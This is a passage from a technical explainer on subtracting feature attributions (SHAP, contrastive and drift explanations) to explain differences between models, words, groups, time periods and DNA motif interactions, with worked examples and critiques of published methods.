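Suppose two models both start from a risk of 40%. Model A adds 20 points if lactate is high, and model B adds 20 points if heart rate is high. Each flags patients whose risk is above 50%. The disagreement classifier returns 1 if only one model flags the patient and 0 otherwise. The baseline is a patient with normal lactate and a normal heart rate.

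| Patient | Risk under A | Risk under B | Difference of attributions (B minus A) | Attribution of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only lactate high | 60% | 40% | Lactate −20 points, heart rate 0 | Lactate 1, heart rate 0 |
| Both high | 60% | 60% | Lactate −20 points, heart rate +20 points | Lactate 0, heart rate 0 |

For the patient with two high readings, switching either reading first makes the models disagree, and switching the other makes them agree again, so both readings have a Shapley value of zero. Subtracting the attributions shows that the models flag this patient for different reasons. Those reasons may not matter to hospital staff who only want to know which patients the new model will treat differently, but they matter a great deal if the heart monitor is unreliable.

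The results differ because the cut-off at 50% discards information. Predicted risks of 49% and 51% count as a disagreement, while 51% and 99% count as agreement. Subtracting the explanations of the two models' labels would exactly explain the difference between those labels, because that difference is still a weighted sum. But the disagreement classifier takes the absolute value of the difference, which is not a weighted sum, so subtracting the explanations doesn't give the classifier's explanation.

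Maier's method, Mocca-SHAP, is meant to compare models that perform equally well but work differently. A disagreement classifier alone can miss such differences, so Mocca-SHAP also explains each model separately.

### Why the model chose one word over another

We can also compare two outputs of a single model. A language model scores every word in its vocabulary, so we can ask why it scored one word higher than another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation mostly credits "from", because a verb that follows it should end in "-ing". But "from" supports "crying" equally well, so this doesn't explain why "barking" scored higher. Explaining the difference between the two words' scores highlights "dog", while comparing "barking" with "walking"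 highlights "stop".

This remedy, which Miller's account of contrastive explanation suggested, cancels evidence that supports both words. It also cancels anything that raises every word's score equally, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out for a method that traces scores back through a network's components.

Let $q_t$ be the score of the word the model chose and $q_f$ the score of the alternative. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients:

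$$\nabla_{x_i}(q_t - q_f) = \nabla_{x_i} q_t - \nabla_{x_i} q_f.$$

Yin and Neubig adapt three methods to this difference. For gradient times input and erasure (occlusion with zeros), the adapted method gives the same result as subtracting the two words' explanations. The third, gradient norm, sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so subtracting the explanations fails, as it did for absolute gradients. If a word's gradients for the two scores are equal and opposite, subtracting the norms gives zero, even though the word strongly affects the choice.

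Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on pairs of sentences in which one word determines the correct grammar, as "Katherine" determines whether "can't help" should be followed by "herself" or "himself". The deciding word ranked higher in contrastive explanations than in ordinary ones, which sometimes did no better than random scores. As in the house-price test of expected signs, an explanation scores well if it matches expectations, whether or not the model relies on the grammatical evidence.

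They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% |

The contrastive versions helped by less than two percentage points overall. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when people most need an explanation, the students did little better than chance.

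### Contrastive explanations of real failures

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to mistakes on standard benchmarks. They look for the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) in a model's answer and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They then explain the difference between the two tokens' scores with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. They found a suitable pair of tokens in only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark.

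In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters was about to write a comma. In the explanation, the word "commas" in the instructions had almost no weight against the comma. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the same word counted clearly against it. Tan and colleagues could explain most of the failures they studied in following instructions, coding and using tools, but many mathematical mistakes remained unexplained. For example, a heatmap of the prompt can't reveal much about why a model wrongly calculates the twentieth power of 1.0175.

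Tan and colleagues applied larger models to cases in which the smallest model clearly preferred the wrong token, and the attributions shifted towards the correct one. They interpret this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But almost any other model would probably do better on cases selected this way. The attributions roughly sum to the difference in score, so their total must shift when that difference does, and the shift adds little evidence. The change in how much weight the instructions receive is more informative.

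Tan and colleagues scale each heatmap by its own largest value, so even that comparison doesn't divide the change between models among the words. If one model gives "commas" −2 out of a maximum of 4 and another gives it −4 out of a maximum of 8, both scaled values are −0.5, although the word's contribution has doubled. In a separate test, masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough on average to reverse the model's preference, which is better evidence that the explanations reflect the model.

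Two other methods compare different inputs to the same model. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) explains a text classifier by comparing a text's internal activations with those of reference texts. Its explanations were best when the references came from other classes and worst when they came from the same class as the text. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps a language model's response fixed, masks part of the prompt, and divides the change in the response's score among the masked tokens. Unchanged tokens get no share, as in a two-point attribution.

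### Gaps between groups and periods

People also ask why a model's predictions are higher on average for one group than for another, or higher this month than last month. If $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_0$ are the two average predictions and $\bar\phi_{i,1}$ and $\bar\phi_{i,0}$ the average shares of input $i$, any complete method with a common background gives

$$\bar f_1 - \bar f_0 = \sum_i \big(\bar\phi_{i,1} - \bar\phi_{i,0}\big).$$

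Subtracting one group's average attributions from the other's cancels the background's average output, provided both groups share the same background. If an analyst instead uses each group's own members as its background, each group's average attributions sum to zero, because the group's average prediction is subtracted from itself. The subtraction then explains none of the gap between the groups' average predictions.

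With a common background, the total is exact, but interactions can still make each feature's share misleading. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives an example with the model $f(x, y, z) = xz + y + z$.

| Earlier inputs $(x, y, z)$ | Output | Later inputs $(x, y, z)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (3, 1, 2) | 9 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 8 | (1, 2, 3) | 8 |
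| (3, 3, 3) | 15 | (2, 3, 1) | 6 |
| Average | 8.67 | Average | 7.67 |

Each input takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both periods, yet the average output falls by 1. We can divide this fall among the inputs by averaging each input's Shapley values in each period and subtracting the first average from the second. With a baseline of zero, half of the product $xz$ goes to $x$, so the average share of $x$ falls from 2.33 to 1.83. The share of $z$ also falls by 0.5, and that of $y$ stays the same. The changes sum to −1, which matches the fall in the average output.

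An engineer who then checks $x$ will find the same values as before. The output fell because high values of $x$ no longer occur together with high values of $z$. The change is in how the two features vary together, and the attribution method splits its effect equally between them. A different baseline would still give −0.5 for each here, because the averages of $x$ and $z$ didn't change.

Shanbhag and colleagues' own method, GroupShapley, pairs each case in one sample with a case in the other and replaces its inputs with its partner's. If drift means the change in average output, the method is equivalent to averaging two-point attributions over the pairs. Each input's share then depends on the pairing. Pairing the rows in table order attributes −0.5 to each of $x$ and $z$. Pairing (1, 1, 1) with (1, 2, 3), (2, 2, 2) with (3, 1, 2), and (3, 3, 3) with (2, 3, 1) attributes 0 to $x$ and −1 to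 $z$. When the two samples contain different people, no pairing is obviously right. Shanbhag and colleagues suggest sorting both samples by predicted value or averaging over all pairings.

They offer other measures of drift, including the Wasserstein distance, which sorts both sets of predictions and averages the absolute gaps between them. It detects changes that leave the average prediction unchanged, for example when some predictions rise and others fall. But subtracting attributions doesn't work with absolute values. For the model $x - y$ with inputs $x = 1$ and $y = 2$ and a baseline of zero, the ordinary shares are 1 for $x$ and −2 for $y$, while the Shapley shares of the absolute change are 0 for $x$ and 1 for $y$.

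The practical test of GroupShapley used a salary model with a simulated fault. On one of three days, the data recorded "springfield" instead of "Springfield", so the model treated everyone as living in the other, lower-paid town. GroupShapley correctly identified location as the cause. But the salary formula was additive, so subtracting ordinary attributions would have found the fault just as easily.

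In *Generalized SHAP*, Bowen and Ungar (2020) calculate Shapley values for any function of a model's outputs. One of their models predicted whether people with criminal records would reoffend within two years. It predicted reoffending for 65% of the Black people in the data and 40% of the White people. Bowen and Ungar find that prior convictions, age and race contributed most to the relative gap of about 63% (65/40 − 1).

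Subtracting average shares would explain the gap of 25 percentage points instead. Dividing each of those shares by 40% gives a list that also sums to 63%, but it may differ from Bowen and Ungar's. In their calculation, the rate for White people also changes as inputs switch from background to actual values, and a ratio isn't a weighted sum of the two rates. Anyone who uses such a list in a debate about fairness should state which gap it divides. *ShapShift* (2026) explains shifts in predictions with Shapley values conditional on subgroups.

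### Changing contributions in wind turbines

Wang's tool for engineers who monitor wind turbines uses subtraction for several of these comparisons. Besides comparing a turbine's brake-pad predictions on two dates, it can keep the date fixed and compare seven models that predict failure from 0 to 30 days ahead. All seven models read the same data. For one turbine on 10 January 2020, they gave the following probabilities:

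| Days ahead | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 17.3% | 11.6% | 43.9% | 16.0% | 30.6% | 34.2% | 26.4% |

The tool plots each feature's SHAP value across the seven models, so an engineer can see which contributions differ at 10 days. Subtracting one model's SHAP values from another's would exactly explain the difference between their predictions, apart from the difference in their average predictions, which SHAP uses as the starting point. But the engineer may learn little about the turbine from this, because Wang trained the seven models separately, and a jump from 11.6% to 43.9% and back could partly reflect chance differences in training.

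Another page compares predictions made at different times for the same target date. Both the data and the model change between predictions, as they did in the study of earnings, so subtraction alone can't separate their effects.

The units of the contributions are also unclear. In the earlier comparison of two January dates, the largest change in a contribution was about 0.30, while the predicted probability of failure changed by only 0.055. The changes in contribution may largely cancel out, or they may be in log-odds rather than percentage points. Log-odds are the usual scale for SHAP explanations of boosted trees, the type of model Wang used.

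### When credit to an unchanged input is the signal

In most of these uses, it is a nuisance when an input that stayed the same gets a share of the change. Geneticists have found a use for it. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by attaching to short patterns in DNA, known as motifs, and some of these proteins only work together. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, search for such cooperation by changing one letter of a DNA sequence and recording how the attributions of the other letters change. If $x'$ is the sequence $x$ with letter $i$ changed, the interaction score of an unchanged letter $j$ is

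$$\phi_j(f, x, b) - \phi_j(f, x', b).$$

Three invented models illustrate this. Each returns 1 when two motifs are present and 0 when neither is. We remove one motif and look at the Shapley value of the other, using a baseline with neither motif.

| Model | Share before removal | Share after removal | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each motif adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both motifs are necessary | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
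| Either motif is enough | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The last row is the saturating network from earlier, where the same change in share looked like an error. Here the negative score correctly indicates that one motif can replace the other.

Greenside and colleagues tested their method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, on 60,000 simulated sequences. A sequence belonged to the positive class only if it contained motifs for both ELF1 and SIX5, two transcription factors. Their network classified new sequences perfectly. Interaction scores were high only for pairs of these two motifs, not for other motifs they had inserted as controls.

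They then trained a network on measurements of where proteins attach to DNA in human blood cells. Motifs for GATA1 and TAL1, which are known to work together, had the highest interaction scores when they were less than 20 letters apart. Some pairs interacted strongly up to about 70 letters apart. This agrees with a separate analysis of genetic variants, in which changes to GATA1 motifs affected TAL1 up to 75 letters away. Explanations of a change rarely have such outside evidence, which here supports both the network's predictions and the method.

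The method is also fast, because one backward pass through the network gives the attributions of every letter. With 1,000 features, changing each one once takes 1,001 passes, whereas testing every pair directly would mean altering about 500,000 pairs.

The scores can depend on which motif the analyst changes. Greenside and colleagues describe them as directional, but this doesn't mean that one protein controls the other. With exact Shapley values, returning either motif to its baseline changes the other's share by the same amount. Any asymmetry must therefore come from the attribution method (here DeepLIFT or gradient times input) or from the replacement letters.

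Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, still consider Greenside and colleagues' method computationally demanding, and object that nobody had tested it on realistic simulated data. Their simulations contain 40 to 80 interacting pairs instead of one. They prefer to read interactions from a network's attention weights, which measure how much it uses one position when processing another. They also penalise the network during training for spreading its attention widely, which reduced the number of false interactions. This approach avoids subtracting attributions, but it requires a network with an attention layer, which Greenside and colleagues' method does not.
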